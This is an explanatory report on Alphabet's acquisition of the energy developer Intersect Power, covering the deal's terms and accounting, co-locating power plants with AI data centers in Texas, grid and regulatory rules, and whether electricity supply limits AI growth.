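# Intersect Power and Alphabet's acquisition: building power plants alongside AI data centers

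## The company, its partnership with Google and the terms of the sale

Intersect, until recently called Intersect Power, is a US energy developer. It builds solar fields, wind farms, batteries and gas-fired generators, mostly on very large sites, and since 2024 it has planned new plants together with adjacent data centers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, agreed in December 2025 to buy Intersect for $4.75 billion in cash, plus the assumption of debt, and completed the purchase on 10 March 2026.

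Alphabet (2025) said it was buying Intersect to bring more data centers and generation online sooner, with each new plant timed to the new demand. The largest AI data centers draw as much electricity as a city, and the wait for a grid connection can run to years. Sheldon Kimber, Intersect's founder and chief executive, had made the same pitch seven months before the announcement. He said Google and its peers care about speed more than anything else, as McDonnell reported in *Power companies get creative to compete for tech deals* (2025). Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors on the *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was short of computing capacity and that its cloud revenue would have been higher if it could have met demand. He did not say how much of the shortage came from power and how much from chips or buildings.

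### Some basic terms

A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is a unit of power, the rate at which a plant makes electricity or a customer uses it. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a unit of energy, the amount that flows in one hour at a rate of one gigawatt. A medium-size city draws roughly one gigawatt. A data center that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses 24 GWh a day.

Capacity means the power a grid can rely on when demand is highest. A solar farm can produce a lot of energy over a year but still add little capacity if demand peaks after sunset. Firming addresses this by using batteries, gas or the grid to supply power when wind and solar fall short.

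An interconnection is the approved physical link between the grid and a power plant or a large electricity user. Grid companies grant it only after studies and any upgrades those studies show are needed. In *Decarbonization, Digitalization, and Electrification*, an essay on Intersect's website, Kimber compares an interconnection to a plug and argues that data center companies long assumed the plug was all they needed. They also need enough electricity at the right time of day, and many want that electricity to be carbon-free.

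Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centers for their own services and for cloud customers, used to address their carbon emissions through contracts. They built data centers wherever suited them and signed power purchase agreements (PPAs), long-term contracts to buy a plant's output without owning the plant, which could be far away. Co-location puts the plant and the data center on the same or adjoining land. If the electricity reaches the data center without passing through the public grid, it is behind the meter. Intersect's co-located sites usually have both a behind-the-meter supply and a grid connection.

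### A developer that kept its plants

Kimber worked in gas and solar power before data centers. According to Intersect's biography of him, *Sheldon Kimber*, he worked at Goldman Sachs and Accenture and spent five years on gas plants at Calpine, a large US power generator. He then became chief operating officer of Recurrent Energy, a solar developer, which developed more than 2 GW of projects in the United States and Canada during his time there. Intersect was founded in 2016.

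Recurrent mostly sold its power projects rather than running them. In the Stanford Hydrogen Initiative podcast interview *Hydrogen Project Development Demystified*, Kimber described himself and his colleagues in those years as "bond packagers and salespeople". He said the developer secured land, permits and an interconnection, and signed a long-term contract with a utility, whose credit rating let the developer borrow cheaply. It then sold the package to a pension fund or another investor content with a modest return, collected a fee and moved on to the next site.

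Kimber founded Intersect on the view that long-term contracts destroy value. Intersect would keep its plants and sell a good part of their output at market prices. The drawback is that lenders much prefer a plant with a guaranteed buyer, and Kimber considers financing the hard part of what the company did. The advantage became clear once inflation returned. Developers who had signed a fixed price and started building three years later often found that the plant now cost more than the contract could repay, while market prices could rise along with costs.

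By the time of the interview, Intersect owned about 2.2 GW of generation and 1.5 GWh of batteries, had arranged $5 billion to $6 billion of project finance, and earned about $200 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation. Its fleet was only partly exposed to market prices. Kimber called it "less contracted" than the average in early 2025 on Latitude Media's podcast *The case for colocating data centers and generation*, but conceded that prices for 15-year contracts had by then risen enough to compensate fairly for the risk.

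Intersect was also unusual in the size of its plants. It lists only a handful, all of them large. Oberon, in California, has 684 MW of solar panels and a 1 GWh battery, which holds about as much energy as the panels make in an hour and a half of full sun. Lumina, in Texas, has 828 MW of solar panels and 640 MWh of batteries, and Athos 3, in California, is 310 MW. In the podcast summary *How Intersect Bypassed the Broken Grid to Build Gigawatt-Scale AI Infrastructure*, Kimber reasons that contracts, permits and interconnection applications take the same number of people for a 1 GW project as for a 100 MW one, "so you might as well build the bigger one".

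Keeping its plants helped Intersect in a way Kimber could not have planned. When renewable energy lost some of its tax advantages under President Trump and other developers ran short of cash, Intersect's operating plants still earned enough to service its debts, Ann Davis Vaughan reported for The Information in January 2026.

### The hydrogen sites

Kimber's second founding idea, which matters more for the sale, was that users of power would have to move to where it was generated. In the windiest and sunniest parts of the country, power had become so cheap and abundant that the grid could not carry it all, and he did not believe anyone would build the lines to do so. His slogan was that load would come to generation, "load" being the industry's term for a large user of power.

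Kimber expected hydrogen producers to be the first large users to move to remote power. Electrolyzers use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. If the electricity is clean, so is the hydrogen, which can replace fossil fuels in steelmaking or fertilizer production. In *Testimony of Sheldon Kimber*, Kimber (2022) told a House subcommittee in February 2022 that clean hydrogen was "a game-changing technology". (He appeared as Intersect's co-founder; the company now calls him its founder.) Late in 2023, Intersect Power still named green hydrogen as part of its business plan. The company's bet that large users would move to remote power predates the AI boom, but it was wrong about which users would move first.

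The design Kimber described for West Texas paired about a gigawatt of generation, split evenly between wind and solar, with a 500 MW electrolyzer, all behind the meter. When the cities to the east needed the power more, the electrolyzer could stop and the plant would sell to the grid. But banks wanted to know how hydrogen made in the Texas Panhandle would reach buyers. The Inflation Reduction Act, the climate law of 2022, subsidized hydrogen production, but far fewer buyers appeared than expected. In early 2025 Kimber told Latitude Media that hydrogen demand "just didn't materialize" and that AI projects had taken the sites instead.

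Data centers have no such delivery problem because their product travels by fiber-optic cable. Most of what Intersect had assembled for hydrogen suited them equally well. At Hereford, in the Panhandle, Vaughan found a field with room for enormous computing campuses, three gas pipelines nearby, and an approved 1 GW interconnection to the Texas grid. The region had no more such interconnections to offer until new transmission lines arrive, years from now. Intersect had planned to make hydrogen at Hereford but switched the site to data centers in 2025. The company was also far up the queue for equipment. The Memphis factory that makes its large transformers, which raise or lower voltage so that power can be transmitted or used, quotes new customers a four-year wait.

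An electrolyzer can follow the wind and sun, while a data center generally runs day and night. At the Meitner site in Gray County, Intersect had planned 800 MW of wind and solar for 400 MW of electrolyzers, then amended its filings to serve 840 MW of data center load, according to New Project Media's *Intersect Power pursuing 840 MW data center conversion*. If the wind and solar stay at the size Intersect first announced, they could not carry that load even with every turbine and panel at full output, so gas, batteries or the grid would have to supply much of it. Kimber's essay estimates that renewables can cover 60 to 70 percent of hours in the best regions, with batteries and gas covering the rest. This is a seller's estimate, though Kimber does acknowledge that switching from hydrogen to computing brought gas into the plan.

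### The 2024 partnership

On 10 December 2024, Google announced a partnership with Intersect and TPG Rise Climate, the climate fund of the private equity firm TPG. Intersect raised more than $800 million at the same time (Intersect, 2024). TPG Rise Climate and Google led the round, and two smaller infrastructure investors, Climate Adaptive Infrastructure and Greenbelt Capital Partners, joined it. The companies did not disclose how much Google invested.

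They also aimed for $20 billion of investment in renewable power by the end of the decade. Intersect hoped to attract this money, presumably mostly from lenders and tax investors, and Google did not promise to spend it.

Intersect would build clean power plants in new industrial parks, and Google would build data centers there and buy the power. Google would be the "anchor tenant", whose presence makes it possible to finance the rest of a development. This was something of a reversal for Intersect, which had started out from a dislike of long-term contracts, although a customer that will take gigawatts at a single site differs from a utility that bargains down the price of a solar field.

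Ruth Porat, Google's president and chief investment officer, explained the company's reasons in *A new approach to data center and clean energy growth* (2024). She wrote that US power projects built between 2000 and 2007 typically took less than two years to get from proposal to construction, while those built between 2018 and 2023 took more than four. She argued that building the plant and the data center together would cut the delay and reduce the need for new transmission lines. Porat called this "power first" siting and presented it as a complement to new lines and better use of the existing grid. Kimber tends to be more pessimistic, often saying that the grid is broken and nobody is coming to fix it.

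The partners promised that the first phase of their first co-located energy project would be operating by 2026 and that the whole project would be complete in 2027. Intersect had already begun to finance it.

### The terms of the sale

A year later Google's partner became Alphabet's subsidiary. The terms that Alphabet announced on 22 December 2025 were these:

- Alphabet would pay $4.75 billion in cash and take over Intersect's debt. Google already held a minority stake from the earlier funding round.
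- It would get the staff, and "multiple gigawatts" of energy and data center projects, in development or under construction, that had come out of the partnership with Google. The first of the joint sites, in Haskell County, Texas, is among them.
- It would not get the plants that Intersect was already running in Texas, nor anything in California, running or planned. Those went into an independent company under the existing investors: TPG Rise Climate, Climate Adaptive Infrastructure and Greenbelt.
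- Intersect would keep its name and run its operations separately, with Kimber in charge, while working closely with the Google team that builds data centers.

Alphabet expected to close the acquisition in the first half of 2026. It did so on 10 March, with the exclusions unchanged, according to *Alphabet Completes $4.75 Billion Acquisition of Intersect Power* (2026), a notice from Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented Alphabet.

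The sale excluded the solar plants and batteries that Intersect had spent eight years building and had deliberately kept. Vaughan says this was because those plants had other investors and customers. Alphabet therefore bought projects, land, interconnections, places in the queue for equipment and the people who know how to put them together, rather than an operating electricity business with revenue. Vaughan estimates the projects in development at 8 to 10 GW, which could be ready or well underway by 2028. Alphabet has said only "multiple gigawatts".

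Kimber probably sold largely because Intersect needed capital. The company had raised a little over $2 billion of equity since its founding, and he described plans to borrow $9 billion for projects in one year and another $10 billion the next. In the same podcast, he wondered how many young AI infrastructure companies would stay independent, and whether a founder would rather own a small part of the build-out or see all of it up close.

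### What Alphabet actually paid

In its quarterly filing for the period to June, Alphabet (2026) reports a final price of $5.868 billion, well above $4.75 billion, and divides it as follows.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Property and equipment | 5,129 |
| Goodwill | 2,174 |
| Debt | −1,214 |
| Other net liabilities, after counting $410 million of acquired cash | −221 |
| Purchase price | 5,868 |

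Goodwill is the amount by which a price exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can identify, net of the debts that come with them. Here it includes the team and the benefits Alphabet expects from combining the two businesses. The property and equipment must be mainly unfinished plants, land and hardware, since the other investors kept the running plants.

Alphabet subtracted the $1.21 billion of debt to reach the $5.868 billion price, so the debt comes on top of that price. Including it, Alphabet took on about $7.1 billion of cost, or $6.7 billion after subtracting the cash in Intersect's accounts. The debt therefore doesn't explain the difference between $4.75 billion and $5.868 billion, even though adding it to the lower figure gives a similar total of $5.96 billion.

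The recorded price of $5.868 billion is about $1.1 billion higher than the announced price of $4.75 billion, and Alphabet's only explanation is the phrase "after purchase price adjustments". There are two likely reasons for the difference. Intersect kept building between December and March, and buyers commonly reimburse sellers for construction spending during such a period. Accounting rules also require a buyer that already owns part of a company to include the current value of that stake in the total, so Google's existing shares may be counted in the recorded price but not in the announced one.

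The cash-flow statement in Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter gives the second explanation some support. Alphabet spent $33.6 billion that quarter on acquisitions and intangible assets, net of cash acquired. Nearly all of that went on Intersect and on Wiz, a cloud security company whose purchase closed a day later, yet the recorded prices of the two, net of their cash, total $34.3 billion. At least $0.6 billion of the combined price was therefore not cash paid that quarter. That could reflect an existing stake in Intersect, but some or all of the amount could equally belong to Wiz. Even if all of it were Intersect's, nearly $0.5 billion of the gap would remain.

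Although Intersect remains separate in other respects, Alphabet consolidates Intersect's results and spreads them across its existing segments. Alphabet's accounts will therefore not show separately whether the subsidiary makes or loses money.

The purchase also raised Alphabet's planned capital spending. In February 2026 the company expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion over the year, according to Google's *Q4 earnings call*. On the April call Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, raised the range to $180 billion to $190 billion "to now include investment related to the acquisition of Intersect". She gave no other reason, so Intersect accounts for the whole $5 billion increase. The money is almost certainly for building Intersect's projects, in addition to the purchase price, because Alphabet reports acquisitions separately from capital spending.

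In July Ashkenazi raised the spending range again, to $195 billion to $205 billion, as Capital Brief's *Alphabet soup* (2026) reported. Intersect does not account for this increase, which the investment analysis *Alphabet Inc* (2026) attributes to faster delivery of computing capacity. About a quarter of the $20 billion that Alphabet added to its plan between February and July was for Intersect. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that, by late October, Alphabet still had to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the final quarter to meet its plan. That amount is more than twelve times what it had added for Intersect for the whole year.

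## Whether data centers should bring their own power plants or rely on the grid

Gayed (2026) says in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* that a very large data center takes 12 to 18 months to build. Getting grid power to it often takes longer. Kimber wants to build power plants on the site. His critics would rather speed up grid connections and keep everyone on one grid, partly because a shared grid is cheaper and partly because they worry about who loses out when a big customer supplies its own power.

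### Where a grid connection gets stuck

To connect a data center, a company first asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts at a given place by a given date. Engineers then model the nearby lines and substations to see what would overload, including on the hottest afternoons and with an important line out of service. If anything would overload, the utility has to build new equipment before it can serve the full load. It also has to order transformers, which can take longer to arrive than the data center takes to build, judging by the Memphis factory's four-year quote to new customers.

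Peak capacity is a separate problem. A strong new transmission line into a region short of power plants doesn't help much on an evening when every plant is already running. Kimber told Latitude Media that most places have spare energy in most hours, but that a new data center could push demand above supply at the few peak moments.

Power plants go through a similar process, and their waits are easier to document. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from Virginia to Illinois and in Washington, D.C., says its studies currently take about two years, according to *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026). For ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, Infrasure's *Meitner Solar (ERCOT-25INR0080)* lists typical times of 18 to 30 months for a generator's studies, one or two months to negotiate the agreement, and 12 to 24 months for construction. The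 total is about two and a half to almost five years, even though Infrasure rates ERCOT as the fastest major grid in the country.

PJM concedes that study speed is the only part of this process its planners can influence. Faster studies will help most where the study is the slowest step, and much less where the utility is waiting for a transformer or a transmission line.

### Kimber's case for building on site

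Kimber wants to bring electricity demand, or "at least some of it", as he told Canary Media, to where the power is generated. He would start with wind, solar and batteries in a windy, sunny place, because in early 2025 he thought these would remain the fastest power plants to build in the United States for at least another five or six years. Gas would supply power when they fell short.

Kimber prefers simple-cycle gas turbines or piston engines, running about a fifth of the time, over combined-cycle plants. A simple-cycle turbine burns gas to spin a generator and releases the hot exhaust. A combined-cycle plant uses that exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, which saves fuel but makes the plant more expensive and slower to build. Kimber estimated that a new one costs about $2,000 per kilowatt and takes five or six years.

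The engines he had in mind need about 12 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour, which makes them roughly 28 percent efficient. Suppose a combined-cycle plant needs 6.5 million and gas costs $4 per million Btu. The engines would then use $22 more gas per megawatt-hour than the plant. If they make only a fifth of the site's electricity, the extra cost averages about $4.40 per megawatt-hour across the whole supply. That looks tolerable if it gets the data center running a few years earlier, though the extra cost rises if gas gets more expensive or the engines have to run more.

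Kimber's customers care so much about time because idle chips are very expensive. His rough budget for a one-gigawatt site was $5 billion to $6 billion for the power plants, $10 billion for the data center building and $30 billion for chips, so the power plants are about an eighth of the total. For the same reason, he said, no one would reduce a data center's power use just because electricity was expensive that hour.

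He said Intersect's largest Panhandle sites could run entirely off-grid, but customers still want a grid connection eventually, as insurance. A connection can also benefit the grid, which can sell spare energy to the data center and draw on the site's batteries or gas power in an emergency.

Two of his claims need more support. One is that wind and solar would cover 60 to 70 percent of hours, according to his essay, or 75 to 80 percent with batteries, according to the podcast. The other is that a hybrid plant can achieve what SunCast, a solar industry podcast, calls "four-nines reliability", meaning 99.99 percent, or about 53 minutes without power a year. The wind and solar share depends on the weather and the size of the batteries. Reliability depends mostly on how many spare gas engines the site has and whether the pipeline keeps delivering gas. No independent modelling of Intersect's sites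 appears to exist for either claim. A proper test would simulate whether the plant could meet the data center's actual load through several years of hourly weather and random equipment failures.

### The Haskell County and Meitner sites

Google and Intersect have announced two joint sites, both in Texas.

The first is in Haskell County, north of Abilene. Its power plant, Quantum, has 640 MW of solar panels and 1.3 GWh of batteries, although the header of Intersect's *Quantum* page gives 840 MW of solar. Quantum was due to start operating in June 2026. The neighboring data center it was meant to serve had only recently broken ground by then, according to Power Magazine (2026). Kimber had said in early 2025 that a "very sizable data center" would come online in 2026. At the usual pace of construction, it will miss that date.

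The second is the Meitner Energy Center, in Gray and Roberts Counties in the Panhandle. Google announced the start of construction on 4 June 2026. The center will have more than 1 GW of wind, solar and batteries, plus gas generators on site. Google promises that clean energy will supply most of the site's power from the first day. Google has not disclosed the data center's computing load, its peak power demand or its opening date.

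New Project Media reported that in 2025 Intersect expected the wind and solar plants for the site's 840 MW load to be in service by October 2027. In its tax application, Intersect expected the first phase of the data center to be operating by late 2028. Infrasure lists Meitner's solar plant at 703 MW in its queue data and the wind farm at 836.5 MW in *Meitner Wind (ERCOT-26INR0113)*. Together, the two are nearly twice the size of the plants Intersect first proposed for hydrogen.

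If the solar panels average 25 percent of their maximum output over a year and the turbines 40 percent, the two plants together average about 510 MW. That is 61 percent of an 840 MW load, which fits Google's promise that most of the energy would be clean. Under those assumptions, 61 percent is the most the plants could supply, because on windy, sunny days they would make far more than the data center could use and the batteries could store only some of the excess. Reaching 75 to 80 percent would take better wind and sun, more plants or a smaller data center. On a still night, the gas generators or the grid might have to carry almost the entire load, so the generators could need nearly enough capacity to run the whole data center even if they supply a minority of its energy.

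Co-location does not always get around the queue, as Meitner also shows. The solar project entered ERCOT's queue in August 2022 and signed its agreement in January 2024. Infrasure now lists it for completion in December 2027, more than five years after it applied. The site still needs a new switchyard and about 14 miles of high-voltage line to reach the grid. Google can move fast there partly because Intersect applied early, for a different customer. Because the site is remote, Google is also building housing for up to 3,500 workers on 800 acres in the next county.

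### A worked example: 640 MW of sun

Quantum's 640 MW is what the panels produce in full sun. At an assumed capacity factor of 25 percent, the average over a year is

640 MW × 0.25 = 160 MW.

A battery holding 1.3 GWh, or 1,300 MWh, could carry a steady 160 MW load for

1,300 MWh ÷ 160 MW ≈ 8 hours.

That covers much of a summer night. A midwinter night in Haskell County lasts about 14 hours, so even in clear weather another source has to supply power for the last few hours before sunrise.

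A cloudy week is far harder to cover. A 160 MW load uses about 27 GWh in seven days. If clouds cut the panels to a third of their normal output, they deliver 9 GWh and leave a gap of 18 GWh. A full battery can supply 1.3 GWh of that, but only once, because there is no surplus solar power to recharge it. Intersect would need about 14 such batteries to fill the gap. Without them or on-site gas generators, Haskell would depend on the grid that week unless Google shut down some of its computers.

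Google hasn't said how much power the Haskell data center will use. If it draws 500 MW, the panels would provide less than a third of its energy over the year, and the battery could run it for less than three hours.

### The case for sharing a grid

Pooling backup is cheaper than having every site buy its own. Suppose ten data centers each need one generator, and any generator is out of order 5 percent of the time. If each site buys its own spare, the ten sites need 20 generators, and each site loses power 0.25 percent of the time, when both of its generators fail. If the sites share a grid, 13 generators are enough to keep the chance of any shortage to about 0.3 percent. A shortage will usually be one generator out of the ten needed, and the sites can split that shortfall among them.

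The example leaves out the cost of the wires and assumes that failures are independent, though a deep freeze or a gas shortage can cause many at once. Pooling still has a large advantage, and it also helps with weather, because clouds over Haskell County don't cover all of Texas. But pooling requires new lines, and Kimber doubts that anyone will build them.

Another objection arises when a data center draws power from an existing plant. In 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus in Pennsylvania from Talen Energy, a power company, along with a ten-year contract for electricity from the Susquehanna nuclear plant next door, according to Latitude Media. The plant was already supplying the grid, so if its output goes straight to Amazon, other customers lose that capacity at peak demand and have to pay to replace it. Jigar Shah, who ran the US Energy Department's loan office under President Biden,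 has criticized the deal for this reason. In November 2024 FERC, the federal energy regulator, rejected an agreement that would have let the plant send more power directly to the campus. Talen and Amazon later changed the arrangement so the power would pass through the grid.

This objection is much weaker against Intersect, which is building new plants rather than taking existing ones that households rely on. At Meitner, it also plans to export surplus power. Other customers could still be worse off, because Intersect's projects compete with everyone else's for transformers, crews and capacity on power lines.

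Google's own position is closer to the critics' than Kimber's talk of a broken grid would suggest. Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of energy, calls on-site power a bridge and defends the central grid. The company's purchases fit that view. By November 2025 Google had contracted for more than 6,200 MW of new generation and capacity in Texas through PPAs. It has also agreed with five utilities to cut or shift up to 1 GW of its computing load when their grids are under stress, which is the kind of flexibility Kimber said no one would offer to save on power. (The two can be reconciled: being able to connect at all is worth more to Google than a cheaper hour of electricity.)

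On this evidence, the best design combines new on-site generation with a working grid connection, which is roughly what Intersect is building at Meitner. Going fully off-grid makes sense mainly as a way to start early, and it is harder to justify once the site can connect to the grid.

### When on-site plants break

Several on-site power systems failed in 2026, according to Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout*. Gas turbines cracked at small projects in the UK and at the Memphis campus of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. At the Stargate site in Abilene, which the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI, backup turbines and cooling equipment had problems. A Vantage data center in Loudoun County, Virginia, ran on diesel generators for nearly 24 hours after its gas plant went offline, and neighbors complained about noise and air pollution.

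AI computing strains generators because thousands of chips start and stop work together, which can make demand jump by megawatts within milliseconds. A large grid spreads these swings across hundreds of heavy spinning machines, while an isolated site has only a few turbines to handle them. xAI added Tesla batteries to absorb the swings. Other developers lacked people who could maintain the turbines and had to call power companies for help.

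Kimber blames inexperience. He told Latitude Media it was "absolutely absurd" how many inexperienced teams were entering the business, and that few companies could deliver a behind-the-meter plant at gigawatt scale. He is probably right about the many would-be developers who own some land and hope to get turbines. But xAI and Crusoe are not in that group, and experience doesn't eliminate the power swings. Intersect's batteries should help with them. The company knows how to run large solar and battery plants, but it hasn't yet shown that it can keep a gigawatt data center running on wind, solar and gas.

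### The federal rules

In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for large users located next to power plants. On 18 June 2026 it ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their existing rules for large users or change them. It wanted them to address faster studies, protection against shifting costs onto other customers, co-location, new services for flexible users, and joint studies of data centers and nearby power plants. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested counting any new commercial or industrial site with a peak of 50 MW or more as a large load.

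PJM had meanwhile tried to nearly require large users to bring their own power. It proposed to cut off large users first if they had no matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

All six operators answered the June orders between 13 and 19 November. PJM proposed to study power plants and large users together in one year instead of two. It would also offer quicker connections to data centers that agree to limit their use of the grid. According to Gayed, these customers would have to cut their demand within five minutes of PJM's call. A customer that failed to do so would be suspended for 120 days, and a second failure would end its service. PJM would cap at 50 MW the demand that a customer can offset with its own behind-the-meter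 generation, which would make co-location less attractive as a way to avoid grid charges.

Other grid operators would require large users without a guaranteed supply to cut back when the wholesale price reached a set level: $25 per megawatt-hour in SPP, which covers much of the central plains; $100 in MISO, its neighbor to the east; $200 in New York; and $250 in New England. These thresholds are low, particularly SPP's, and a data center with its own gas engines could accept them much more easily than one without. MISO would also charge a $250,000 application fee to discourage developers from filing speculative requests in several places.

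None of this will shorten waits soon. FERC still has to approve PJM's new process. It would start in late 2027, and the first projects would finish it in 2029, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026).

### The Texas rules

FERC's orders don't govern either of Intersect's sites, because both connect to ERCOT. The evidence is in their connection agreements, which are needed because part of the Panhandle belongs to SPP and location alone doesn't settle the question. *Transmission Contract Filing* (Yamin, 2025), submitted to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, contains the agreement that the utility Oncor signed for Quantum's battery. Cross Texas Transmission's *Generation Interconnection Agreement Filing* (2025) covers Meitner.

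Texas passed its own law, Senate Bill 6, in 2025. Owners of sites with a peak demand of 75 MW or more must help pay the utility's cost of connecting them. They must also disclose whether they have requested a similar connection elsewhere in Texas, so that ERCOT doesn't plan for the same data center twice. New large users must accept cuts to their power supply when ERCOT orders emergency outages. An 840 MW data center at Meitner would clearly be large enough for these rules to apply, and Haskell almost certainly is too.

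According to Compute Law Blog, the law counts on-site generators as backup generation if they can't export to the grid and can serve at least half of the site's demand. The owner must disclose them, and in an emergency ERCOT can direct the data center to run on them or reduce its load. The rule would cover Meitner's gas plant if it is big enough to power the site on a windless night and Intersect doesn't connect it to sell power to the grid.

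The law is strictest about deals like Susquehanna, in which a new data center connects to an existing power plant. The commission must review these deals and can impose conditions, including requiring the data center to cut its load during certain events. Under the provisions reproduced by Counsel Stack, a plant that offered ERCOT dispatchable capacity (power it can turn on when asked) before the deal must still be able to offer at least as much ahead of an emergency. For example, a gas plant that used to offer 400 MW would have to make 400 MW available again when ERCOT asked, and the data center would have to find other power or shut down temporarily.

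Intersect's sites appear to avoid that review because their plants are new, but they would still be subject to the ordinary limits on large users. Those limits matter most during a long stretch of cold, cloudy weather, when Haskell is weakest. Its battery can run out just as the rest of Texas needs more power, and ERCOT could then order the data center to cut back.

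## Whether power limits AI growth, and whether developers need to own it

On-site plants cost more than grid power and give their owners more to repair, so a data center company will want one only if waiting for a grid connection would cost it even more. That depends on how much the supply of electricity limits AI growth. Even if the limit is serious, Google may not have needed to buy a power developer, and most of its rivals have managed without owning one.

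### The case that power is the limit

Caroline Golin was Google's global head of energy market development until mid-2025. When she joined in 2018, the energy team had six or seven people and worked mostly on sustainability goals. By the time she left, she told Latitude Media (2026), the biggest question for the company's agenda was whether it could get enough energy. She explained that the US built too many power plants up to about 2012, data centers bought the surplus power cheaply, and then hardly anyone built a plant for ten years. Energy teams at Google and its competitors had never had to plan for a shortage of capacity.

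Pichai's remark that Alphabet's cloud revenue would have been higher with more computing capacity fits her account, but it is weak evidence about power because he didn't separate power from chips. In March 2025, the Washington think tank CSIS called electricity supply the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. The research firm Gartner also calls power a binding constraint, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026). Mills (2026) took her headline, *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, from a similar warning by Goldman Sachs.

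The long-range forecasts look worse. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, starts with 5 GW of American AI data centers in 2025 and a projected 50 GW by 2030. If capacity grew tenfold again by 2035, it would reach 500 GW. Running constantly, those data centers would use about 4,400 terawatt-hours (TWh, or thousands of GWh) a year, more than all the electricity American customers buy today.

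### What companies have built so far

Horton's starting figures come from a forecast by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. The forecast, presented in EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), is that the power needed for the largest training runs will grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year and reach 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The forecasters extended past trends and, as Epoch AI acknowledges, did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power, so this is a forecast of how much power AI companies will want.

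Power supply has kept pace so far, at least at the largest sites. The record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is growth of 2.3 times a year, within the forecast range, although a data center's capacity differs somewhat from a training run's demand. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. Computing capacity can grow faster than power because AI hardware does roughly 40 percent more work per watt each year.

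Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five data centers of a gigawatt or more to come online during 2026. Colossus 2, the second of xAI's Memphis data centers, had the fastest schedule. By November it was the largest AI data center in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Stargate, the OpenAI building program that includes the Abilene site, had 0.3 GW operating in April 2026 and was projected to have more than 9 GW by 2029. To reach that, it would have to roughly triple its operating capacity every year, faster than the record sites have grown.

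The 5 GW starting point was probably too low. Epoch later estimated that AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and it isn't plausible that the US had only a sixth of that. If the US had half, or 15 GW, reaching 50 GW by 2030 would mean a bit more than tripling, and another five years at the same growth rate would lead to about 170 GW in 2035. That would still be very hard to supply, but it is a third of Horton's figure.

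Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Gillett (2026) takes a middle position in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, arguing that America has enough electricity but the problem is getting it to where data centers need it. Regional forecasts support him. Goldman Sachs expects demand from all US data centers to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027. It sees elevated reliability risks in the Mid-Atlantic, the Mid-Continent and the Northwest, but perhaps only marginal effects in Texas and Georgia, where companies plan more power plants.

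The choice of country matters even more. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* points out that 30 gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. The US and China can absorb it more easily.

Power has influenced where AI companies build and has delayed particular sites, but it hasn't visibly slowed overall growth. Nobody knows how fast AI would have grown with unlimited power, and there may be little power to spare. The International Energy Agency counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, and finds that electricity production and distribution are barely keeping up (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*).

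### What a late start costs

A data center that draws 1 GW around the clock uses

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 GWh, or 8.76 TWh a year.

At $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs

8.76 million MWh × $60 ≈ $526 million a year.

Kimber roughly estimates that the building and chips for such a site cost $40 billion. Gillett puts the cost of the 1.2 GW Abilene site at well over $40 billion, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt. A year of electricity therefore costs between 1 and 2 percent as much as the building and chips.

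A delay costs much more. Suppose the $30 billion of chips last five years and the $10 billion building lasts twenty. The site then costs about $7 billion a year, including electricity but not interest or staff. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earned a little over two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). At two dollars of revenue per dollar of cost, the site would bring in $14 billion a year, $7 billion more than it costs, so each day of delay would lose about $19 million.

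If on-site power costs twice as much as grid power, the company pays an extra $526 million a year. Paying that for three years before switching to the grid adds up to about $1.6 billion, which is worthwhile if the on-site plant gets the data center running at least 12 weeks sooner. If the company pays double for ten years, the plant has to save at least nine months. This supports using on-site power as a bridge to the grid, but makes the case for staying off-grid permanently much weaker.

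A delay costs more if the chips have already arrived, because they lose about $16 million of value a day even when switched off. Anthropic tries to avoid this by committing to buildings early and ordering most of the chips later. The calculations also assume that customers will buy all the extra computing. That seems safe now, since both Alphabet and Anthropic report more demand than they can serve, but it's the assumption most likely to fail over ten years.

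### What Google gains by owning a developer

Golin argues that the purchase gives Google options on power, meaning the right to use a certain amount of power at a certain place later without having to use it. Google can't know exactly which sites it will want in 2029, so it would like to hold several options and choose among them. She says that in the US a company can now get such an option only by owning the power. For about five years, Google had been considering having its own supplier, but at first the idea made no sense because the energy team's job was mostly to meet a sustainability goal.

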